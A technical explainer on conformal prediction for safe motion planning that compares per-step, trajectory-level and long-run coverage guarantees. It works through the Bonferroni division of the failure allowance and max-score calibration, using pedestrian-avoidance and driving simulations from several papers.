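# Per-step, whole-trajectory and long-run coverage in conformal safety guarantees

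## What a conformal guarantee says and what a safe episode requires

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting an error margin around a prediction. The user runs a trained predictor on examples with known outcomes, records how wrong each prediction was, and uses those errors to draw a region around every new prediction. The region contains the true value with a probability the user picks, such as 95%. For example, a robot crossing a hall full of pedestrians must plan around where people will be, but the neural network that forecasts their paths is sometimes wrong. With a region around each forecast, the robot can avoid a disc instead of a point.

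*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) presents a controller that works this way. In one of the paper's simulations, a robot moves past three pedestrians over 20 time steps. A complete run is called an episode, and its length in steps is the horizon (here T = 20).

The robot's operator wants an episode without a collision, but conformal prediction provides a probability that a region contains a value. How much this helps the operator depends on whether the probability applies to one time step or to all 20 together. Some methods offer only average coverage over a long period of operation.

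### From past errors to a region

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s onward. Engineers mostly use a variant called split conformal prediction, which trains the predictor on one part of the data and measures its errors on another. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the general algorithm, which works as follows for a single pedestrian's position at step 5 of the crossing.

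1. Train the forecaster on some of the recorded crossings, then freeze it.
2. Take the n remaining crossings, the calibration set. In each one, forecast the pedestrian's position at step 5 and measure the distance to the true position. This distance is the nonconformity score, and a larger score means a worse forecast.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Pick a failure allowance δ, the largest acceptable probability that the region leaves out the truth. The threshold C is the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.
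5. In a new crossing, draw a disc of radius C around the forecast for step 5.

With n = 39 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 40 × 0.95 = 38, so C is the 38th smallest of the 39 scores. If that score is 0.4 metres, the disc has a radius of 0.4 metres, and the pedestrian will be inside it at step 5 with at least 95% probability.

Once the new crossing is over, its score joins the 39 old ones, making 40. If nothing sets the new crossing apart from the old ones and no scores tie, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 ranks, counting from the smallest. If it ranks 38th or lower, at most 37 old scores lie below it, so the 38th smallest old score is at least as large and the disc contains the pedestrian. If it ranks 39th or 40th, at least 38 old scores lie below it and the pedestrian is outside the disc. The disc therefore contains the pedestrian with probability 38/40, which is exactly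 95%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage without ties equals ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉/(n+1), so it exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1).

The "+1" in the formula counts the new crossing. With 40 calibration crossings, taking 95% of 40 would again select the 38th smallest score, and the true coverage would be 38/41, or 92.7%. The formula gives the 39th. It also sets a minimum amount of data. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) derives the condition n ≥ (1−δ)/δ, which means at least 19 examples for a 5% allowance. With 18, the formula would require the 19th smallest of 18 scores, so only an infinite region keeps the guarantee.

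The coverage probability holds regardless of the forecaster's quality. A bad forecaster produces large scores and hence a large disc, which may leave the robot no way through the hall.

### Why the trajectory is the unit of data

The whole proof depends on the assumption that "nothing sets the new crossing apart." Formally, this is exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples doesn't change their joint distribution. Exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independent draws from one distribution, which are always exchangeable. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are also exchangeable, even though each draw affects the next.

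The steps within one crossing are not exchangeable, so the 780 positions recorded in 39 crossings of 20 steps each cannot be treated as 780 exchangeable scores, which would allow a much smaller δ than 39 scores do. A pedestrian who stops to check a phone at step 7 is also away from the forecast path at steps 8 and 9, so large errors come in runs, and shuffling the steps would break up the runs. Forecasts made at the start of the crossing also tend to get worse the further ahead they reach.

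But if the operator records whole crossings separately and under the same conditions, swapping Monday's with Tuesday's does not change their joint distribution. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) relies on this property, and *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) treats it as one of the main ways to make conformal prediction work for time series. Each trajectory is then a single data point. Its steps may depend on one another in any way, and it supplies one score for step 5, one for step 6, and so on. The 2,000 calibration trajectories in the scene with three pedestrians therefore count as 2,000 examples, even though they contain 40,000 steps.

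*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) compared pooling steps with calibrating on whole routes, using models that follow written directions through a building and choose the next viewpoint at every step. The conformal region here is a set of candidate moves. With all steps pooled and a coverage target of 90%, the sets for one model, DUET, contained the correct move at 85.4% of steps on average. With one score per route, and with scores also rescaled by the model's confidence, the figure was 96.5%, but the sets averaged 6.7 moves instead of 2.6. The shortfall under pooling cannot be attributed to pooling alone, because the model had already seen the calibration buildings but not the test buildings, so the routes themselves were not exchangeable either.

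### Three guarantees

A step is a miss if any pedestrian is outside the region at that step, and m_t is 1 if step t is a miss and 0 otherwise. The table compares the three guarantees, with δ and the target miss rate α both set to 5%.

| Guarantee | In symbols | For the robot in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step coverage | For each t ≤ T: P(m_t = 0) ≥ 1 − δ | Name a step in advance, say step 5. In at least 95% of crossings, everyone is inside the regions at that step. |
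| Trajectory-level coverage | P(m_t = 0 for all t ≤ T) ≥ 1 − δ | In at least 95% of crossings, everyone is inside the regions at all 20 steps. |
| Long-run coverage | (m_1 + … + m_T)/T → α as T grows | As the robot keeps operating, the share of steps with a miss settles at 5%. |

The first two rows differ only in where "all t" appears. It is outside the probability in per-step coverage, so δ bounds the chance of a miss at each step, and inside the probability in trajectory-level coverage, so δ bounds the chance of any miss during the episode. The two can differ greatly. If the regions fail exactly once in every 20-step crossing, at a step chosen uniformly at random, each step has 95% coverage but every crossing contains a miss.

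Long-run coverage describes a single long sequence of steps and involves no probability. T in that row is the length of the whole sequence, which may span many crossings. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), an online method that enlarges the regions after a miss and shrinks them after a success, achieves long-run coverage without assuming exchangeability. This is an advantage in a hall where the crowd at noon walks differently from the crowd at nine.

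The long-run guarantee doesn't control where the misses fall. Over 1,000 crossings of 20 steps each, a 5% miss rate comes to about 1,000 misses. There could be one in every crossing, or they could all fall in the busiest hundred. Cleaveland and colleagues call this kind of averaged, asymptotic coverage insufficient for safety-critical applications such as self-driving cars. That seems right about what the guarantee alone can establish for one drive. It doesn't settle whether a controller that uses ACI drives safely in practice, which is an empirical question.

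Recent work still uses guarantees of this type for safety. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) proves that the long-run probability of safety converges to 1 − α. The main theorem of *When World Models Lie* (2026) is a hybrid. It guarantees with high probability that the fraction of steps with a miss over a whole new trajectory stays below a certain bound, and a trajectory with a few misses can satisfy that bound.

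### What safety requires

Lindemann and Cleaveland's team write the robot's task as a constraint. Let x_t be the robot's state at step t and Y_t the pedestrians' true positions, and let c(x_t, Y_t) be a number that is negative when the robot is too close to someone. If the robot must keep half a metre away, c is the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus 0.5. The controller has to achieve

P(c(x_t, Y_t) ≥ 0 for all t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ,

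with δ per episode. The "for all t" is inside the probability, and it could hardly go anywhere else. A robot that hits someone at step 13 has had an unsafe episode, however well the other steps went. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) adopts the same convention from the opposite side and counts a trajectory as a failure if at least one of its states is in the failure set.

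Of the guarantees in the table, only trajectory-level coverage has this form. Per-step coverage does not determine how often an episode contains at least one bad step, and long-run coverage gives no probability for any particular episode.

### Two meanings of "marginal"

Papers in this area often describe their coverage as marginal, and the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

In probability theory, the marginal distribution of one variable is its distribution when the others are ignored. Marginal coverage in that sense is coverage at one step on its own, as in the first row of the table. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) uses the term similarly, defining marginal coverage as a separate probability for each test point.

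Conformal prediction researchers normally use "marginal" differently, to describe a guarantee whose probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the test case. A footnote in the 2024 survey warns readers not to confuse this with a marginal distribution. A guarantee can be marginal in this sense without being marginal in the first. Feliren and colleagues prove that their sets contain the correct move at every step of a route at once, and they still call the result marginal because the probability averages over routes. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "marginal" in an abstract which row of the table a paper belongs in.

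Even trajectory-level coverage is an average, so it can hold while misses are frequent in some settings. Suppose nine crossings in ten take place in a quiet hall, where the regions hold throughout the episode 99% of the time, and the tenth takes place in a crowd, where they hold only 59% of the time. The average is 95% and the guarantee holds, but in a crowd the robot has a miss in about two crossings out of five. The guarantee also averages over calibration sets. A set of 39 recorded crossings may, by bad luck, yield discs that are too small, which makes a miss more likely in every later crossing that uses them.

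### From a covered step to a safe step

The planner connects these forecast guarantees to the distance constraint by keeping a margin as large as the prediction region.

If the disc at some step has a radius of 0.4 metres, then under the half-metre rule the planner accepts only paths that stay at least 0.9 metres from the forecast position. When the step is covered, the pedestrian is inside the disc and therefore at most 0.4 metres from the forecast position, so the robot is at least 0.5 metres from the pedestrian and the step is safe.

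The general version needs one more quantity, the Lipschitz constant L, which caps how much c can change when a pedestrian moves by one unit of distance. For the half-metre rule, L = 1. Write Ŷ_t for the forecast and C_t for the radius of the region at step t. The planner requires c(x_t, Ŷ_t) ≥ L·C_t, and at a covered step it follows that

c(x_t, Y_t) ≥ c(x_t, Ŷ_t) − L·‖Y_t − Ŷ_t‖ ≥ L·C_t − L·C_t = 0.

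If every step of the episode is covered, every step is safe. The episode is therefore safe with at least the probability that it has no miss, which is at least 1 − δ under trajectory-level coverage. Lindemann and colleagues prove this for model predictive control (MPC), in which the robot uses fresh forecasts at each step to plan several steps ahead but carries out only the first action. The proof therefore needs only the regions for one step ahead. It also requires the planner to find a path with the full margin at every step, and it assumes that the robot's movements do not change how the pedestrians walk.

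The same reasoning applies to goals as well as obstacles. In an example from the 2024 survey, a robot has to come within 0.6 units of two sites whose locations are measured only by noisy sensors. The planner aims to bring the robot within 0.6 − C units of each sensed location, where C is the conformal bound on the sensor error. If the robot gets that close and the error is at most C, the robot is within 0.6 units of the real site.

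A margin cannot turn a weaker guarantee into a stronger one. Combined with a margin, per-step coverage implies that each step taken alone is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Long-run coverage implies only that violations, the steps at which the robot actually breaks the half-metre rule, eventually make up at most a fraction α of all steps, which can still allow many collisions.

Covered steps are safe, so every violation involves a miss, but a miss need not cause a violation. The pedestrian may leave the disc on the side facing away from the robot, or while the robot is at the other end of the hall. A miss can do harm only if someone leaves the disc towards a robot that is already close by. Coverage therefore gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation, but the bound can be very loose. A robot whose regions miss at 5% of steps might go for months without touching anyone. That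 record would depend heavily on the layout of the hall and the habits of the people in it, and the conformal guarantee would not ensure a similar record in a busier hall.

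## Covering each step separately and dividing the failure allowance

The quickest way to get regions for a whole crossing is to run the radius formula once per time step, with a 5% allowance each time. The number of crossings that contain a miss then depends on whether misses at different steps tend to occur in the same crossings, which the formula doesn't measure.

### How many episodes contain a miss

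Let p_t be the probability of a miss at step t. However the steps depend on one another,

max(p_1, …, p_T) ≤ P(at least one miss) ≤ min(1, p_1 + … + p_T).

The lower limit holds because any crossing with a miss at step 5 counts as a crossing with a miss. The upper limit holds because each crossing with a miss adds at least 1 to the total number of missed steps, so the probability of a miss cannot exceed the average number of missed steps per crossing, which is the sum of the p_t. This upper limit is called Boole's inequality.

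With 20 steps and a 5% miss probability at each, the limits are 5% and 100%, and both can occur.

| How the misses fall | Episodes with at least one miss | Expected missed steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered: one episode in twenty has a miss at every step, and the others have none | 5% | 1 |
| Independent: each step has its own 5% chance of a miss, whatever happened before | 64% | 1 |
| Spread out: every episode has exactly one miss, at a random step | 100% | 1 |

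The 64% is 1 − 0.95²⁰. The last column is the same in every row because expected counts add up regardless of dependence, so 20 steps with a 5% chance of a miss at each average one missed step per crossing. Per-step coverage controls this average. An operator who takes "95%" to be the chance of a crossing without a miss is right only if every crossing with a miss has one at all 20 steps.

The survey by Sun (2022), *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, states the same limits in terms of coverage, as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. If each of 20 regions has 95% coverage, the probability that all 20 contain the true values is at most 95% and at least 1 − 20 + 20 × 0.95, which is zero.

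### Clustering in real forecasts

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2022), in *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments*, provide some evidence on which pattern is realistic. They worked with collections of time series, such as the records of many hospital patients, and distinguished two kinds of coverage. Cross-sectional coverage fixes a time step and averages over series, so it is the same as per-step coverage. Longitudinal coverage follows one series and requires that, after some initial period, each new value falls inside its interval with at least the target probability, given the series so far. In their opening illustration, cross-sectional coverage is 90% even though the intervals for one series in ten never contain the true value.

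Their experiments used a recurrent neural network to forecast white blood cell counts, insurance claims, COVID-19 cases, brain signals and electricity load. With ordinary split conformal intervals and a 90% per-step target, average coverage over the last 20 steps was between 88.6% and 90.3%, but in the least-covered tenth of the series it was only 58–69%. The 58% comes from the electricity data, which were split by date, and that breaks exchangeability. Without that dataset the range is 62–69%. Selecting the worst series would produce some gap by chance, but independent misses at a 10% rate would leave the worst tenth with about 77% coverage, so the misses did cluster in particular series. These forecasts therefore seem to lie between the clustered and the independent pattern.

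Lin and colleagues regard low longitudinal coverage as a defect, and it is one for a patient whose intervals are nearly always wrong. One version of their method widens the intervals of series whose recent errors were large and narrows the others. It raised coverage in the worst tenth of series to 69–75% with little change in average width. They claim no longitudinal guarantee for it and argue that a useful one is impossible in finite samples without strong assumptions about the data.

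Evening out the misses does not make episodes safer, because at a fixed per-step miss rate, fewer episodes contain a miss when the misses are bunched together than when they are scattered. If every series had exactly 90% coverage at each step, given its own past, the misses would be independent and 88% of 20-step episodes would contain at least one.

### Dividing the allowance

To get trajectory-level coverage, the operator can pick a per-episode failure allowance δ and give each of the T steps an allowance of δ/T. The radius at step t is then the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ/T)⌉-th smallest of the n calibration scores for that step. By Boole's inequality, the probability of a miss anywhere in the episode is at most T × δ/T = δ. Statisticians call this method the Bonferroni correction and routinely use it when they run many tests at once.

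*Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced this split for multi-step forecasts. Its theorem covers recurrent networks that output all future steps at once. Lindemann and colleagues later removed that restriction, so the forecaster may also feed its own predictions back in as inputs. Neither proof requires misses at different steps to be independent.

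In the hall with 2,000 calibration crossings, a 5% per-step allowance sets the radius at the 100th largest score. If 5% is instead the allowance for the whole 20-step episode, each step gets 0.25% and the radius is the 5th largest score. How much the radius grows depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If the errors follow a two-dimensional bell curve, it grows by 41%, from 0.4 metres to about 0.57. If the probability of an error exceeding a given size falls only with the square of that size, it grows by a factor of 4.5, to about 1.8 metres. A planner may find a way through the hall with a radius of 0.57 metres but not with one of 1.8 metres.

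Sun calls Bonferroni regions very conservative, and "often uninformative" over 20 steps. That is fair in many cases, but it depends on how the misses overlap. With a 0.25% chance of a miss at each step, the probability of at least one miss is 5% if no episode has more than one, 4.9% if misses are independent and 0.25% if they all fall in the same episodes. When misses are independent, the correction is barely conservative, and the larger discs are needed to cover all 20 steps. The correction becomes wasteful when misses overlap, because the sum then counts the same bad episode many times.

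Dividing the failure allowance wasted little in the synthetic tests by Stankevičiūtė and colleagues. They forecast five steps ahead with 1,000 calibration series and a 90% target for all five steps together. Across ten noise settings, between 90.6% and 94.6% of test series had no miss, compared with the 90.4% expected if misses at different steps were independent. They also tested two methods without a conformal guarantee. A network that predicts quantiles directly covered all five steps in 57–67% of series, and a network that estimates its uncertainty by randomly switching off units did so in less than 6% in every setting.

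Several later methods try to reduce the waste at longer horizons. Sun's own proposal uses the calibration trajectories to estimate a copula, a function that describes how the errors at different steps depend on each other. It then searches for a set of per-step radii that together contain the required share of those trajectories. Sun offers a coverage proof, but the search tunes many radii on the same trajectories used to certify them, and the simple ranking argument behind split conformal prediction does not extend to that. Galvão Lopes, Goubault and colleagues (2024), in *ConForME*, also build on split conformal prediction, and say that existing methods for predicting several steps ahead lack efficient intervals that take little computation. A simpler approach is to calibrate the largest error in each trajectory, which removes the need to divide the failure allowance.

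### What division costs in data

Dividing the allowance also raises the minimum amount of calibration data. The condition for a finite radius, n ≥ (1−δ)/δ, now applies to a per-step allowance of δ/T, which turns it into

n ≥ T/δ − 1.

With a failure allowance of 5% per episode, a single step needs at least 19 calibration trajectories, 20 steps need 399, and 200 steps need 3,999. With only the minimum number, each step's radius equals the largest calibration error at that step, so one outlier trajectory can determine the size of a disc.

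T is the number of time steps, so it depends on how often the controller plans. A ten-second drive has 20 steps if the controller plans twice a second and 200 if it plans twenty times a second. The faster controller needs ten times as many trajectories for the same drive, even though errors at neighbouring steps are then nearly identical, which is when summing the per-step failure probabilities most overstates the overall risk. Slower planning needs less data but leaves longer gaps between the sampled instants, and the guarantee doesn't cover those gaps. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres between steps if it plans twice a second.

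Data shortages of this kind are easy to overlook. Lin and colleagues considered the Bonferroni correction for their comparison, but found that it would have given infinitely wide intervals on every dataset except the insurance claims. Their blood-count data had 100 calibration patients and 30 steps, and a 10% per-episode allowance requires 299 patients. They also report that the original code of Stankevičiūtė and colleagues never produced infinite intervals because it left out the "+1" that stands for the new series. The finite intervals it returns in such cases lack the stated guarantee. The largest of 100 scores only ensures a per-step miss probability of at most 1/101, which adds up to about 30% over 30 steps, three times the target.

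Lin and colleagues add that the length of a series, such as a patient's number of visits, may not be known in advance. A robot's operator can set T to the length of the longest episode the robot is allowed to run. Shorter episodes are then safe to include, but part of their failure allowance is assigned to steps they never reach.

### The open-loop and closed-loop theorems

Lindemann and colleagues use the divided allowance to prove that a planner keeps its distance for a whole episode. At step t, their planner looks for a sequence of controls that minimises a cost J while keeping the full margin at the next H steps:

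c(x_τ, Ŷ_τ|t) ≥ L·C_τ|t for τ = t+1, …, t+H.

Here Ŷ_τ|t is the forecast made at step t of the pedestrians' positions at step τ, and C_τ|t is the radius for that forecast. As before, c is negative when the robot is too close to someone, and L caps how fast c changes as a pedestrian moves.

An open-loop controller solves this problem once, at time zero with H = T, and carries out the entire plan without observing the pedestrians again. It uses the T regions with radii C_1|0, C_2|0, …, C_T|0, each with a per-step allowance of δ/T. With probability at least 1 − δ, all T regions hold at once, and the margin then keeps the robot safe at every step. The theorem requires the planner to find a solution only once, but this may be hard because forecasts made at time zero are poor for later steps such as step 20, so the later discs are large.

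The closed-loop controller is MPC, which re-solves the problem at every step. Over an episode with H = T = 20, it uses 210 different regions (20 at time zero, 19 at step 1, and so on). If the proof required all of them to hold jointly, each would get a failure allowance of 0.05/210, and the operator would need 4,199 calibration trajectories.

It needs only 20 of them. For example, the planner chooses the robot's position for step 8 at step 7, using the forecast made at step 7, and checks it against the one-step-ahead radius C_8|7. Earlier plans also included a position for step 8, but the robot never carried out those parts, so it doesn't matter whether their regions held. Safety at step 8 therefore depends only on C_8|7, and safety throughout the episode depends on C_1|0, C_2|1, …, C_T|T−1. With δ/T for each, the sum is again δ. The closed-loop theorem thus gives the same probability as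 the open-loop one, with much smaller discs for the steps the robot actually carries out.

The regions further ahead steer the robot away from places where it will soon have no acceptable move. A planner with H = 1 would satisfy the same theorem as long as it always found an acceptable next step, but it might move the robot into a corner between two groups of people and then find none.

That possibility is why the closed-loop theorem has to assume feasibility at every step. Finding a plan at step 7 that keeps the full margin until step 17 does not ensure that such a plan exists at step 8. The new forecasts may have moved the discs across the robot's path, and the horizon now includes a step that the old plan did not cover. A controller is recursively feasible if a solution now implies a solution at the next step. Lindemann and colleagues do not prove that their controller has this property.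 They argue that assuming feasibility is reasonable when pedestrians' positions change little between the end of one planning horizon and the end of the next, and they point out that the region for a given step usually shrinks as that step approaches.

If the assumption sometimes fails, the loss is easy to state. An episode is safe if it has no miss and the planner finds a solution at every step, so

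P(violation) ≤ δ + P(no solution at some step).

Calibration data from pedestrians alone cannot bound the last term, because it depends on the robot's route, its brakes and the shape of the hall. The term is also likely to be largest in a dense crowd, where a violation is already most likely. Larger discs increase it, so lowering δ may raise this term while reducing the other. Both theorems also assume that pedestrians walk as they would have without the robot.

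### The pedestrian simulation

In the simulation with three pedestrians, Lindemann and colleagues set δ = 0.05 per episode and tested the open-loop regions on 500 new trajectories. All 20 discs from time zero contained the pedestrians in 498 of the trajectories, or 99.6%.

With 2,000 calibration trajectories, each step has a miss probability of about 0.25%. Independent misses would have spoiled about 24 of the 500 trajectories, and completely clustered misses about one. The actual number was two, so the misses overlapped heavily. This is unsurprising for forecasts made at time zero, because a pedestrian who has strayed from a forecast by step 10 is usually still off it at step 15. Dividing the allowance was therefore much more cautious than the 95% target required. One-step-ahead errors may overlap less, because they start afresh with every new forecast.

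Replanning lowers the cost J, which penalises high speeds and so also serves as a proxy for distance travelled. Over the 500 test trajectories, J averaged 414 for the open-loop controller and 367.1 for the closed-loop controller, 11% less. The open-loop robot has to go around the large discs computed at the start for late time steps. With replanning, those discs shrink as the robot approaches, so it can take a more direct route.

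### The driving simulation

The second experiment simulated a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. The controller planned twice a second for 30 seconds, or 60 steps, looking 10 steps ahead. No open-loop plan existed for the whole run. The researchers used 1,500 calibration trajectories and ran the closed-loop controller on 100 test trajectories. The car broke the distance constraint in one run. One-step-ahead coverage was 99.985%, or about one miss in 100 runs of 60 steps.

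The paper presents the single violation as confirmation of the closed-loop theorem, under which at most 5 runs in 100 should fail. However, the controller used in CARLA differed from the one in the theorem in how it split the allowance, how it chose the radii and how strictly it enforced the margin.

Lindemann and colleagues divided δ = 0.05 by 30, although the run had 60 steps. Each step therefore had an allowance of 0.05/30, which adds up to 0.10 over the run. With this change alone, the theorem still holds, but with a 10% per-episode allowance. The 5% figure applies to any 30 steps chosen in advance. They justify the choice by the limited supply of calibration data, since CARLA produces trajectories in real time. But 60 steps need only 1,199 trajectories for finite regions, and they had 1,500, so they could have guaranteed the 5% allowance for the whole episode. The correct split would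 have replaced the second-largest calibration score at each step with the largest, which might have made the discs inconveniently big.

The choice of radii weakens the proof more. For each number of steps ahead, the radii were similar at different times in the run, so the researchers used the smallest of them throughout. At every other time, the disc is smaller than the calibration formula requires, and its coverage has no proven lower limit. The theorem would still apply if they had used the largest radius. The similarity of the radii suggests that the loss of coverage is limited, but each radius is the second-largest of 1,500 scores, and extreme scores vary a lot by chance. Taking the minimum over a whole run therefore tends to select a radius that is small by chance. The measured one-step coverage is reassuring if it refers to the reduced radii, but the paper doesn't specify whether it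 does.

The planner also used slack variables, which turn "keep at least this distance" into "keep this distance or add a penalty to the objective". The researchers added them because the car in CARLA did not move exactly as their simplified vehicle model predicted, and without slack the planner sometimes had no solution. With slack, the planner always returns a plan, so the feasibility assumption holds, but it no longer helps because the plan may not keep the margin. At a step with positive slack, the car can be too close even if the pedestrian is inside the disc. The model mismatch is a problem even when the slack is zero, because the proof assumes that the car arrives exactly where the planner put it. An error of 20 centimetres in the car's position reduces the margin by 20 centimetres.

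So the theorem does not apply to the CARLA controller as run, and the result of 1 violation in 100 runs is only empirical evidence. It is still quite a good result. If the runs are independent draws from the conditions of interest, a standard 95% upper confidence limit on the violation probability is about 4.7%. This limit does not depend on conformal prediction, and it would be the same for a controller with hand-picked margins that also had 1 violation in 100 runs.

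### Spending the allowance unequally

The proof requires the per-step allowances to add up to δ, but they can differ. An operator can assign a larger allowance to a step where the robot must pass through a narrow doorway and smaller ones where it has more room. Suppose the total allowance is 5% and the doorway comes at step 12 of 20. If that step gets an allowance of 2%, the other 19 share the remaining 3%, about 0.16% each. The disc at the doorway shrinks because its coverage level drops from 99.75% to 98%, and the other discs grow slightly.

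An unequal split of the allowance requires more data. The step with the smallest allowance determines how many trajectories the operator needs, and an equal split makes that allowance as large as possible. In the doorway example, the unequal split raises the minimum from 399 trajectories to 633.

Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, build a grid-based route planner around this idea. For each cell and time, the planner computes a confidence c, the share of calibration trajectories whose largest forecast error at that time was no bigger than the distance from the cell to the nearest forecast obstacle. Cells farther from forecast obstacles therefore tend to get a higher c. The planner then searches for a fast route through cells whose confidence stays above a floor. If the route has confidence c_t at step t, the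 theorem bounds the probability of an unsafe episode by the sum of (1 − c_t).

A floor on each c_t does not keep this sum small. With a floor of 95%, the bound for a 20-step route can reach 100%, the same as without dividing the allowance. One version of the planner controls the sum better because it can add a penalty of −log c_t to each step's travel time. Since −log c is never less than 1 − c, the total penalty is an upper bound on the failure probability. A planner that capped this total at 0.05 would keep the 5% per-episode limit while choosing how to divide the allowance among the steps.

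The theorem assumes that each step is safe with probability at least c_t, but the planner's method of computing c_t doesn't quite guarantee this. The planner assigns c = 1 to any cell further from the obstacles than the largest recorded error, so a step there adds nothing to the sum. But with n calibration trajectories, the planner can certify a probability of at most n/(n+1), so each such step should add at least 1/(n+1). Over T steps the total is then at least T/(n+1), and keeping it to at most δ again requires n ≥ T/δ − 1, even if the failure allowance is divided unequally between steps.

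This planner also introduces a selection effect. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage at a level that the user fixes before looking at the calibration scores, but the planner reads the levels off the scores and then picks, from a large number of possible routes, one that looks safe. The chosen route will tend to pass through cells whose confidence came out too high by chance. The operator could avoid this by choosing the route and its allowances with one half of the calibration data and computing the radii with the other half, but this would require more trajectories. Liang and colleagues illustrate the grid planner with an example run and do not measure how often the bound holds, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

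### Adding up over longer runs

The same addition appears in work on reinforcement learning, where a system learns its behaviour by trial and error. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) studies simulated driving in which conditions such as traffic density change from one episode to the next. The method forecasts the context, a numerical summary of the coming conditions, and puts a conformal region around that forecast. A second network predicts a pessimistic value for the car's clearance at each of the next n steps, where n is now the number of steps, not the size of the calibration set. A filter then accepts only actions that keep the pessimistic clearance above a margin for every context in the region.

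Two different failures enter the bound. The context lies outside its region with probability at most α, which here is a failure probability and not the target rate of an online method. If the context is inside, the true clearance at any one step falls below the pessimistic value with probability at most q. The context is the same at all n steps, so α counts once, while q counts at every step. The probability of insufficient clearance somewhere in the next n steps is therefore at most α + nq. For a longer run of T steps, Tomashevskiy cuts the run into blocks of n and adds up the blocks:

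P(insufficient clearance at some step) ≤ ⌈T/n⌉(α + nq).

With α = 0.01, q = 0.001 and n = 10, a block fails with probability at most 2%. The bound is 40% for 200 steps and reaches 100% at 500 steps, where it guarantees nothing. If the 200 steps belong to one episode, the 40% bound is looser than necessary, because the context stays fixed within an episode. α could then count once for the whole run instead of once per block, which gives α + Tq, or 21%.

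The assumptions behind α and q are demanding. Conformal calibration supports only the context region, and even there the contexts drift over time, so past and future ones are not exchangeable. The analysis simply assumes that the clearance network is pessimistic often enough in every context and that the filter always finds an acceptable action. If the filter finds none, the fallback is to brake in the lane, which the bound does not cover.

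The measured collision rates are nevertheless low. In a motorway-merging task where conditions changed after 30% of episodes on average, 17.5% of runs without any safety layer ended in a collision. A fixed safety constraint reduced that to 6.7%, forecasting without the conformal region to 2.0%, and the full method, which adds the region, to 0.2%. The extra caution therefore works in this simulator, but the collision rates do not test whether α and q are correct, since a filter can prevent nearly all collisions while its clearance forecasts fail more often than q allows.

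## Calibrating one score for the whole trajectory

An operator can avoid adding up per-step failures by giving each recorded crossing a single score. The score is the largest forecast error in the crossing, after multiplying the error at each step t by a positive weight w_t:

R = max(w_1·‖Y_1 − Ŷ_1‖, …, w_T·‖Y_T − Ŷ_T‖).

Each of the n calibration crossings gives one such score, and C is again the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest of these scores, but δ now applies to a whole episode. In a new crossing, the disc at step t has radius C/w_t.

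The ranking argument from split conformal prediction works for any score, so R ≤ C with probability at least 1 − δ. A maximum is at most C exactly when every term in it is at most C. Hence R ≤ C means the same as

‖Y_t − Ŷ_t‖ ≤ C/w_t for every t from 1 to T,

and the crossing has no miss with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof involves only one event, so there are no per-step failures to add up, and the errors may depend on one another in any way.

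With n = 39 crossings, T = 20 steps, δ = 0.05 and weights fixed in advance, C is the 38th smallest score, as in the single-step example, and all 20 discs are finite. Splitting δ equally across the steps would require the 40th smallest of 39 errors at each step (40 × 0.9975 = 39.9, rounded up), so every disc would be infinite. Finite discs require at least 399 crossings with the equal split but only 19 with the single score, which would still require only 19 if the robot planned ten times as often.

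The single score is also hardly conservative. If no scores tie, the probability of a crossing without a miss is exactly 95% in this example, regardless of how the misses overlap. When misses rarely overlap, splitting gets about as close to 95% and gives similar discs, if there is enough data for it.

### Choosing the weights

With equal weights, all 20 discs have the same radius, and the late steps, where forecasts are worst, mostly determine it. If errors are around 5 centimetres at step 1 and half a metre at step 20, the disc for step 1 is about ten times as wide as it needs to be, and the robot may avoid passing someone even when its forecast of their next position is almost exact. Giving later steps smaller weights corrects this.

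Cleaveland and colleagues set aside some calibration trajectories and use them to find non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the (1−δ) quantile of the scores as small as possible. Without the condition on the sum, setting every weight to zero would minimise the quantile.

Their pedestrian study used 50 trajectories to choose the weights, with δ = 0.05. The optimiser in effect leaves out two of the 50 and takes the largest error among the other 48 at each of the 20 steps. Each step's weight is inversely proportional to that error. Since the weights add up to 1, the reciprocals of the radii add up to 1/C, so minimising C means minimising the harmonic mean of the radii. This favours shrinking discs that are already small. Taking a centimetre off a 10-centimetre radius counts about a hundred times as much as taking it off a one-metre radius. An operator who cares more about the later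 discs could use a different objective without losing the guarantee.

The direct formulation uses a yes/no variable for every trajectory and step to mark which error is largest. Cleaveland and colleagues drop these variables and only require each trajectory's score to be at least as large as all of its weighted errors. They prove that this doesn't change the optimal value. On the pedestrian data, dropping the variables cut the average solving time from 0.53 to 0.21 seconds.

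The 50 trajectories cannot also supply the scores for C. The optimiser fitted the weights to those crossings but not to the new one, so the scores are not exchangeable and the new crossing is more likely to fall outside the envelope. Computing C from other trajectories restores exchangeability. An operator with 39 crossings could use 20 for the weights and the remaining 19, the minimum, for C. It might be better to guess the weights, for example by assuming that errors grow in proportion to time, and use all 39 for calibration. A bad guess makes some discs too large but does not reduce coverage.

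### Single score against equal split

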